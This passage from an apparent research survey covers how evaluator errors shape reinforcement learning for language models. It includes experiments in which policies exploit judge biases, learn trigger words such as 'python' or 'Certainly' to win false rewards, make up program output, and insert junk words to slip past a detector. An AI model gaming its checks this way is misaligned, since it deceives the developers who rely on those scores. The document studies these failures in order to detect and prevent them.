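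The judge's weights did not change during training. The share could rise because the policy exploited more of the judge's errors, or because it had fewer real improvements left to make. Either way, further training with the weak judge did harm. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, that policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

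The judge's errors fell into three groups of similar size. It credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, only implied the required content, or covered the right topic without making the required point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrank while the policy was really improving. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked.

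Even a reliable judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that after training with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges assessing overall quality without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These rubrics mostly reward responses for including particular content, so adding claims raises the score even if some of them are false.

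Policies can also exploit a judge's biases, such as a preference for flattery, self-praise or length. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that planted eight known biases in a judge to see whether policies would find them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight, after between 68 and 478 steps.

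### Scoring by the policy's own probabilities

When a reference answer exists but can be worded in different ways, the training code can compute a reward without an evaluator. The policy writes its reasoning, the training code inserts the reference answer after it, and the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to that answer. Gupta and Joshi describe several versions of this idea.

The first, VeriFree, is closely related to exact match. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy would answer "Cambridge" 60% of the time, "Cambridge, England" 30% of the time and "Oxford" 10% of the time. If the reference answer is "Cambridge", exact match gives 1 on 60% of attempts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.6. VeriFree gives 0.6 every time. The average is the same, but the reward on each attempt no longer depends on which answer the policy produces. VeriFree still has exact match's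 main flaw, since it gives no credit for the 30% of answers that add "England". Adding equivalent reference answers helped only slightly.

One unexpected word can make a long answer's probability tiny, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their product is only 0.08. RLPR instead uses the mean, which is 0.63. On general questions, RLPR's score ranked a random correct response above a random incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a judge. Probability-based rewards still score correct paraphrases too low.

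A policy can't earn this reward with an empty or meaningless answer, because the training code supplies the answer being scored. But the reward doesn't check the reasoning, so any text that makes the reference answer more probable will score well.

### Checkers and judges side by side

The table compares checkers that match final answers with the two main kinds of judge.

| | Answer checker | General-purpose judge | Judge trained to verify answers |
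|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost no computation, but someone must write the rules | One model call per response, more if it writes out reasoning | One call to a model that can be small, plus labelled responses for training it |
| Coverage | Short answers in forms that the rules anticipate | Free-form answers and rubrics in most subjects | Answers similar to those in its training data |
| Typical error | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms | Accepts incorrect answers | Varies, but often rejects unusual correct answers |
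| Exploitability | Low when answers are hard to guess | Often high, with some judges accepting most near-empty responses | Ranges from very low for xVerify to complete collapse for Huang, Zeng and colleagues' tuned judge |

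## What evaluator errors do to training

The harm from an evaluator's errors depends largely on whether the policy can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or the response, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to write a keyword that triggers errors, but it can't influence random errors.

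### How random errors weaken the signal

Let f be the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate, and let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct response scores 1 with probability 1 − n, and an incorrect one scores 1 with probability f. One formula gives the average score in both cases:

f + (1 − f − n)c = f + Jc.

The factor J = 1 − f − n is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect responses at the same rate.

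GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. If a share a of the responses is correct, the mean of a large group is f + Ja, and the subtraction leaves

J(c − a).

A perfect evaluator would leave c − a, so random errors multiply the average signal by J.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which the errors also change. The evaluator accepts a share q = f + Ja of all responses, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). On average, a correct response's advantage is J/σ higher than an incorrect one's.

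*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured two evaluators on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark (MATH-500). As Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones, so its J is 0.896. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. The table shows the gap J/σ for two problems, assuming the same error rates on both.

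| Evaluator | J | Gap if the policy solves the problem 25% of the time | Gap if it solves it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2.31 | 4.59 |
| Rule-based checker | 0.896 | 2.15 | 4.33 |
| Language-model judge | 0.502 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

On the harder problem, the checker preserves 94% of the perfect evaluator's gap, slightly more than expected from its J. The judge preserves only 23%, less than half of what would be expected from its J, because its false positives raise the standard deviation. About 88% of the responses the judge accepts on that problem are wrong, yet the average update still favours correct responses.

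### Why a rare false positive matters on hard problems

An average doesn't show how an error affects a single group. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong and the evaluator accepts one, that response gets the same advantage as a lone correct one, about +2.65. If the evaluator had rejected all eight, there would have been no update. On a problem that the policy never solves, even a false-positive rate of 1% means that about 8% of groups will contain an accepted response, and every update will favour a wrong answer.

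A false negative does less damage on a hard problem. If the evaluator rejects the only correct response in a group of eight, all eight score 0. The policy doesn't learn from the correct response, but the update doesn't reinforce the wrong ones either.

Random false positives reward a different wrong response each time, so the resulting updates tend to cancel out over many groups. The updates add up when the same kind of wrong response passes every time.

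### When training goes backwards

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the gap J/σ to predict how a policy changes under GRPO. Let w be the probability that it answers a given problem incorrectly. In the simplest version, with one correct and one incorrect kind of response,

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. As long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, w falls towards 0. If J is 0, w has no tendency to move either way, and if J is negative, w rises until the policy is always wrong. Noise that leaves J above 0 changes how long learning takes but not where it ends, hence the paper's title.

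To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
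| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changed at J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the slow decline the formula predicts for a value so close to zero. One possible reason is that the training software gave 0 to any response over the length limit. If the failing policy wrote longer responses, this rule would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

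The experiment doesn't show that noise leaves the final result unchanged, because every run stopped at the same step and none of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one by then.

At a J of 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives. The standard deviation of the reward, σ, explains this better than the late-stage prediction to which Rad and colleagues relate it. They predict that errors die out faster when there are no false negatives, which would make false negatives the more harmful error. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. By the same formula, the order reverses once the policy solves a problem more than half the time, so false positives are the more harmful error mainly on hard problems.

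With a KL penalty, training should instead settle where the pull towards the reference model balances the reward. The smaller J is, the closer this point is to the reference model, so longer training can't recover all of the lost accuracy.

### How much noise a model can tolerate

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate evaluator errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and no KL penalty, and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that every correct answer to those questions scored 0 and every wrong one scored 1. With 40% of questions reversed, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. With 50% reversed, training failed. These results fit the theory, because J is 0.2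 at a 40% flip rate and 0 at 50%.

However, most of this gain required little information about which answers were correct. Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that counted stock phrases such as "we know that" and ignored the answer. The same model reached 70.2% with this reward, but its accuracy later fell because it kept reconsidering its reasoning until it ran out of space. Some models' scores rise even with random rewards. A benchmark on which counting phrases works almost as well as checking answers is a poor test of how much noise a model can tolerate.

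Models also differ in how much evaluator error they tolerate. Qwen2.5-3B still learned with 40% of rewards reversed, though more slowly than the 7-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0% with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

The harm also depends on whether errors affect whole groups or single responses. Errors on single responses did more harm in an experiment by Plesner and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, although Lv and colleagues expected such errors to do little. Reversing all the scores in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual scores lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that a unanimous group stays unanimous when all its scores are reversed, so it still produces no update. Flipping individual scores at a rate of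 10% would turn 57% of unanimous groups of eight into mixed groups, which produce updates unrelated to correctness.

The effect of noise also depends on the training setup. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) found that random reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no cap on the size of each update. Restoring the cap in a short test recovered about 6 points. Noise can also damage skills that the training doesn't target. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a general science test, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

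### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors on a simple arithmetic task, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so the researchers had an oracle score for every response. They then introduced chosen errors into the checker and trained two models on its scores for 500 steps with *DAPO*. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions.

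| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that set a formula on its own line | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
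| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Untrained model, for comparison | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The paper sorts the damage into three patterns. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends near the result it would reach without evaluator errors. In a plateau, it stops improving too early, and in a collapse, it loses what it had learned. These patterns recurred with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

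Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, though OLMo trained with 50% random false negatives still ended 13.5 points below the clean result. A policy can often learn to avoid a systematic false negative. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. If a checker instead rejected every answer in some subject, the policy could not avoid the error and would learn nothing about that subject.

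Systematic false positives caused the plateaus and collapses. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the correct value, almost every response received full reward by about step 50. Responses in the same group then all got the same reward, so the updates stopped and the models never learned to get the last digits right.

Both trigger words reliably made the checker err, but their effects differed because they changed how the models approached the problems. With "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output because it couldn't run the program. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

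The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. The checker that rejected English had a J close to 0 at first, yet training succeeded. The "python" checker can start with a very low false-positive rate and still destroy the policy. In another test, the checker accepted only the upper or lower half of the original band around the correct answer. It accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

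### Why one trigger stalls training and another ruins it

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two measurements made before training. One is the trigger's frequency, the share of responses that contain it. The other is its conditional advantage, the average advantage that those responses would get from the oracle score:

C(t) = (1/|S|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S,

where S is the set of responses containing the trigger t, and A*(y) is the advantage of y under the oracle score. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be correct more often than the others.

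They tested the explanation on about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. For each one, they trained the model with a checker that accepted any response containing the phrase. These are four of the results:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Oracle score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
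| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

"To the result" and "add the first" appear in ordinary working, as in "add 740.756 to the result". They spread along with correct solutions until every response contained them and training stalled. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as harmful by conditional advantage but half as common. Correct responses usually didn't contain it, so it disappeared before the false rewards could spread it, and the policy learned the task.

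The experiment used one run per phrase, and a time limit cut 18 of the runs short, so the boundary between harmless phrases and those that ruin training is only approximate. Which errors ruin training also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the checker for that phrase made no errors and training went normally. But this model collapsed when the checker accepted nearly correct answers at any tolerance except the strictest, 0.01%, while the other models only stalled.

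A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped using the trigger and did almost as well as with a perfect checker.

Similar patterns appear with real evaluators. Training collapses when a judge accepts empty responses, because they are easy to produce and never correct. The test suites in Zhang's experiment also accepted some wrong answers, but those mistakes were varied and did little harm.

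### What occasional oracle scoring repairs

The checker's own scores can't reveal this kind of damage. Suppose the share of responses it accepts rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of wrong ones among them rises from 10% to 30%. The reward curve goes up, but the share of responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 45% to 42%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no monitor can detect the problem from the training record alone. The record would look the same if every accepted response were correct, because the checker would have given the same scores. Detecting the errors requires another source of information about correctness.

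Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional oracle scores would be enough, using the faulty checker for most steps and the oracle for the rest. In the cases that had stalled, using the oracle on one step in ten let the policy approach the clean result, though it took longer. With "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and the oracle was needed on every second step to prevent it.

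In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger. Once every response contains the trigger, the faulty checker gives them all the same score and its steps produce no update, so the policy learns only from the oracle steps. In the "python" case, the faulty checker's steps harm the policy before it reaches that point. Occasional oracle scoring therefore protects the policy's accuracy, but it doesn't make the checker usable, because by the end of such a run the checker accepts nearly every wrong answer.

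### Training on wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang reached a much less reassuring conclusion than Lv and colleagues. They removed the correct answers from their set of supposedly wrong ones, which left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these with GRPO. It scored lower than the same model trained on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME and 8.5 on the AMC, an easier competition. When they mixed wrong answers with correct ones, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, and was about 1.5 points lower at a share of 10%.

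A wrong reference answer does more than add noise because it can make J negative. The checker rejects every correct response to that question, so n is 1 and J equals −f, which is negative whenever the policy sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so the policy found them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher with these answers than with correct ones.

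Even with wrong answers throughout, the policy didn't collapse. It performed about as well as a policy rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Each wrong answer fits only one question, so probably little besides the format carried over to new questions. The policy beat the untrained model on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than that model when both had several attempts.

When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as reference answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. This drop is unexpected because a policy rarely matches random numbers, and *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* argues that a wrong reference answer affects training only if the policy can produce responses that match it. A possible reason for the drop is that accidental matches provided most of the rewards. With the groups of 16 that Zhu and Kang used, the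 only matching response in a group gets an advantage of +3.87.

Errors by human annotators had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on 600 database questions from BIRD. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained with the original reference answers than with the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement between the two studies to the type of error. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions, while Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers followed the model's own mistakes. The results are also closer than the conclusions suggest, because Lv and colleagues emphasise the climb from 5% and Zhu and Kang emphasise the shortfall from clean training. On MATH-500, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered the score of Lv and colleagues' model by 3.8 points. Zhu and Kang's models ended a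 little over 3 points below clean training when half of the reference answers were wrong.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, a correction can in principle undo the effect of random errors. Cai and colleagues propose two. The backward correction rearranges the formula for the average score and replaces each score r with

(r − f)/J.

For the judge with f = 0.336 and J = 0.502, an accepted response then scores 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. On average, correct responses score 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1 and incorrect ones score 0.336 × 1.32 − 0.664 × 0.67 = 0, as they would with a perfect evaluator. This correction requires both error rates and becomes unstable as J shrinks, because dividing by a J of 0.1 makes every score, including the mistaken ones, ten times larger.

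The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, n. Cai and colleagues describe it as reweighting the terms of the update so that the average direction matches the one a perfect evaluator would give. For example, accepted responses could get a weight of n and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − n). For correct responses, the average weight is (1 − n)n − n(1 − n) = 0. For incorrect ones it is fn − (1 − f)(1 − n) = −J, so training makes them less probable whenever J is positive. The false-positive rate, f, affects the size of this average but not the weights. To estimate n during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck about 10% of the responses that the rules reject.

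Both corrections have to come after GRPO's normalisation. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the scores, which normalisation would cancel. Egashira and colleagues remark that the remaining effect amounts to a change in the learning rate. This would explain why a correction can make up for slow learning, but it also suggests that a developer could get some of the benefit by adjusting the learning rate directly.

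Correcting for evaluator errors produces the largest gains when the errors are artificial. Gupta and Joshi found that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on the format of the response. With evaluators' natural errors, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rules. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates of learned reward models from a labelled sample, and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

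Both methods assume the error rates are the same for every question, and wrong reference answers break that assumption. If half the questions have wrong reference answers, J is close to 1 on one half and negative on the other. A correction based on the average rates treats both halves alike, so it still pushes the policy towards the wrong answers. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true share of wrong answers, and it still did no better than ordinary GRPO. Four other variants of GRPO, including *DAPO*, didn't make up the loss either. On the BIRD questions, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected answers, and one did considerably worse than with no correction.

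According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy learns to trigger. The backward correction can't work once the policy has fully learned the trigger, because the checker then accepts every response. At that point f is 1 and n is 0, so J is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

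## Training gains that do not show the score was right

A designer who can't measure an evaluator's error rates may judge it by training a model on its scores and checking whether benchmark accuracy rises. Lv and colleagues' reward for stock phrases already casts doubt on this test. In some setups, accuracy rises even when the reward contains no information about correctness.

### Random rewards and wrong answers

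In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems, changing only the reward between runs. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 after 300 steps, from a starting score of 49.4%.

| A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| it matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
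| it matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer reward used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and gave credit to responses that repeated that answer. If any of these rewards had been presented as a new checker, the training gains would have made it look successful.

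The results did not carry over to other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers, and the random, wrong-answer and format rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse. The gains also varied by test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data cutoff, rewards for correct answers did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

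The starting score was also unusually low. When Shao, Li and colleagues replaced the default prompt with a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, the untrained model scored 68.8%, 19.4 points higher than with the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat a properly prompted untrained model. The low starting score makes the gain from training look larger, but it doesn't explain how random rewards produced that gain.

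### Clipping and existing habits

Random rewards raise and lower the probability of each response equally often, so their effects should cancel. This holds even if most rewarded responses are correct, because most penalised ones are then correct too.

Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one training step can move the policy. With their settings, a reward stops raising a token's probability once that probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this cap at 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the cap is 1.02, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Likely tokens therefore have more room to rise than unlikely ones, and the policy shifts towards outputs it was already likely to produce.

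Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code and make up the output. Before training, it did so in 65% of its responses, and was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points. Rewarding the word "python" ruined the policy in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, whereas writing code more often helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its responses with code are more often correct.

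The direct evidence on clipping is mixed. Without clipping, the average gain disappeared, but some individual runs still reached high accuracy. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO drifted towards options that were likely at the start, even in a simple choice problem without a language model, while a plain policy-gradient method did not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the part it removed was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped update. This calculation ignores direction, which matters because a small bias in a constant direction accumulates over many updates, while random changes largely cancel. Their runs without clipping are stronger evidence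 against the clipping explanation than this calculation is.

### Memorised benchmarks

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data may also have included MATH-500. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word on 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, it completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

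Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers. To test this, they trained on newly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved performance steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

The first experiment leaves little doubt that MATH-500 is contaminated for this model. The second is weaker evidence because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their age. They require long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might have failed there because the model had no useful behavior to strengthen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers in the model that switch it from reasoning to recall. But it treats questions that the model got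 wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

### Stronger models

Chen, Li and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. If n of G responses are correct, the scores of the correct responses, measured from the group mean, should add up to

n(1 − n/G).

Under random rewards this sum is zero on average, so the expected loss is the whole amount. For a group of 16 responses, the loss is 4 when half are correct but only 1.75 when 14 are correct. This explains why a strong model loses less under random rewards, but not why it improves, since a group with nearly all responses correct provides little training signal even when the rewards are accurate.

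Their experiments do show that the effect is not confined to Qwen2.5-Math. A Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training became unstable and accuracy dropped. This result doesn't rule out contamination as a cause, because Chen, Li and colleagues note that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may be contaminated too but did not make similar gains, which suggests that contamination is not enough to produce the effect. Shao, Li and colleagues found that the 1.5B model did improve, though more slowly.

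Newer evidence suggests that neither contamination nor strength fully explains these gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic arithmetic problems. The earlier version came from the end of general pre-training, and the later one had some further training on more selective, task-focused data. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With the earlier version's responses, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With the later version's responses, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points. Memorised answers can't explain these gains because the problems were newly generated. Response quality can't explain why the two versions gained different amounts, since they learned from the same responses.

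In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run exceeded 23% without that instruction. The random tokens gave the model no problem to solve, so the training must have brought out something it could already do.

Existing habits seem to matter in every account, but the role of clipping is unsettled. Gupta and Joshi also consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

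### Majority vote instead of a reference answer

If a model can improve without correct answers, a designer might try leaving them out of training. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), Zuo and colleagues sample several responses to a question, treat the most common answer as the reference answer, and reward the responses that match it. They train on a benchmark's own questions but don't use its stored answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%.

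At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose that out of 100 responses to a question, 10 give the same wrong answer, 5 give the correct one, and 85 give wrong answers that are all different. The majority answer is wrong, but 85 of the 100 rewards are right, because the 85 other wrong answers correctly get 0. When the majority answer is right, every reward is right, so the overall 92% implies that about 87% of rewards were right on questions where the majority answer was wrong.

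In the example, all 10 rewards of 1 go to a wrong answer, and the 5 correct responses get 0. Youden's J is therefore negative on this question, as it is when the reference answer is wrong.

Accuracy can rise even if the model's most common answer to some questions is wrong, because the model rarely answered those questions correctly before training. Suppose a model answers six questions correctly 50% of the time and four others 10% of the time, and the correct answer is its most common one only for the first six. Its accuracy is 34%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%. The model has become more consistent without learning to solve a new problem. This suits training on a small set of questions at test time, because the model is scored on those same questions.

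#### Why long runs collapse

Longer training on a large collection gives worse results. A study by He and colleagues, as described by Gupta and Joshi, found that every reward computed from the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training score kept rising.

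The score can rise during a collapse because it measures agreement among responses. Suppose four of eight responses give the same wrong answer, two give the correct answer and two give other wrong answers. The average score is 50% and the accuracy is 25%. GRPO gives the four matching responses an advantage of +1 and the others, including the correct ones, −1. If this continues until all eight responses give the popular wrong answer, the score is 100% and the accuracy is zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote each round.

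Even when the majority answer to a question starts out correct, it can become wrong during training, because updates from other questions also change the model. A policy could get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, accuracy on the training responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes. Both measures can warn of trouble without stored answers, but they can't show whether a stable majority answer is right. Average accuracy can also hide losses. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 21.6% of problems were lost across three models and only 0.7% were newly learned, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

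An outside check makes a large difference. A model trained with a system that required a Lean proof of the majority answer averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when it trained on correct answers.

### Controls that isolate the score's contribution

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) recommends running uninformative rewards as controls and testing several model families. Suppose a new checker raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 25 points. A random reward adds 21.4 points under the same conditions, so the checker's information accounts for only about 4. This small difference doesn't prove the checker is bad, because even a reward based on correct answers beats the random one by only 7.7 points. A poor checker and a perfect one would therefore produce similar gains with this model and benchmark.

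A format-only reward shows how much of a gain comes from giving answers that the scoring program can extract. With the default prompt, about 21% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH-500 had no extractable answer before training, so its score could rise considerably without any improvement in its mathematics. Neither control can replace the other, because the random reward produced the larger gain in this experiment, but the format reward might do so for another model.

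A second model family is most informative if random rewards don't help it. OLMo2-7B met this condition in Shao, Li and colleagues' experiments, so a gain on that model would be better evidence that the checker's scores carried information. A model's family doesn't guarantee that it meets the condition, as the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions shows, so the designer also has to train the second model with random rewards.

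Testing on problems published after the model was trained rules out memorised answers. The 2025 AIME met this condition for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Generated problems can provide a larger set, but they don't rule out gains from habits the model already had, because Mao and colleagues' random rewards produced gains on generated problems.

Each comparison also needs several runs. When Mao and colleagues trained the later OLMo version on the earlier one's responses, the average run gained only 4.5 points from a start of 13.5%, but the best run ended at 80.0%. Picking the best run by its test score requires the correct answers, which the reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

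Few published results pass all these checks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Comparing two evaluators on the same Qwen model is still informative, because both runs start with the same tendencies and memorised problems. The rise from the untrained model's score is much weaker evidence for either evaluator.

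## Choosing and auditing an evaluator

Benchmark gains are weak evidence that the evaluator scored answers correctly, so a developer also has to examine the evaluator itself. The developer can do much of this before training, while mistakes are still easy to fix.

### Rewriting the task to suit a checker

Changing the question is often easier than improving the checker. For "Write 16/64 in lowest terms", the checker must recognise every way of typing 1/4. "Write 16/64 in lowest terms as m/n and give m + n" has the answer 5, which exact match can check with almost no normalisation. The AIME often gets its whole-number answers this way. The new question is a slightly weaker test, though, because a policy that inverted the fraction to 4/1 would also answer 5.

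Requiring a format, such as three decimal places, settles whether 0.333 is acceptable, but the score then also depends on whether the policy follows the instruction. A policy that writes 0.3333 gets the same 0 as one that makes a mathematical error.

If an answer is easy to guess, the developer can ask for a general method instead and test it on several hidden instances. Random guessing gets one yes-or-no question right half the time, but gets ten in a row right only 0.1% of the time. Hidden instances give less protection against a consistent mistake. For example, a leap-year function that returns true for every year divisible by 4 passes ten hidden tests unless one of them uses an exception like 1900.

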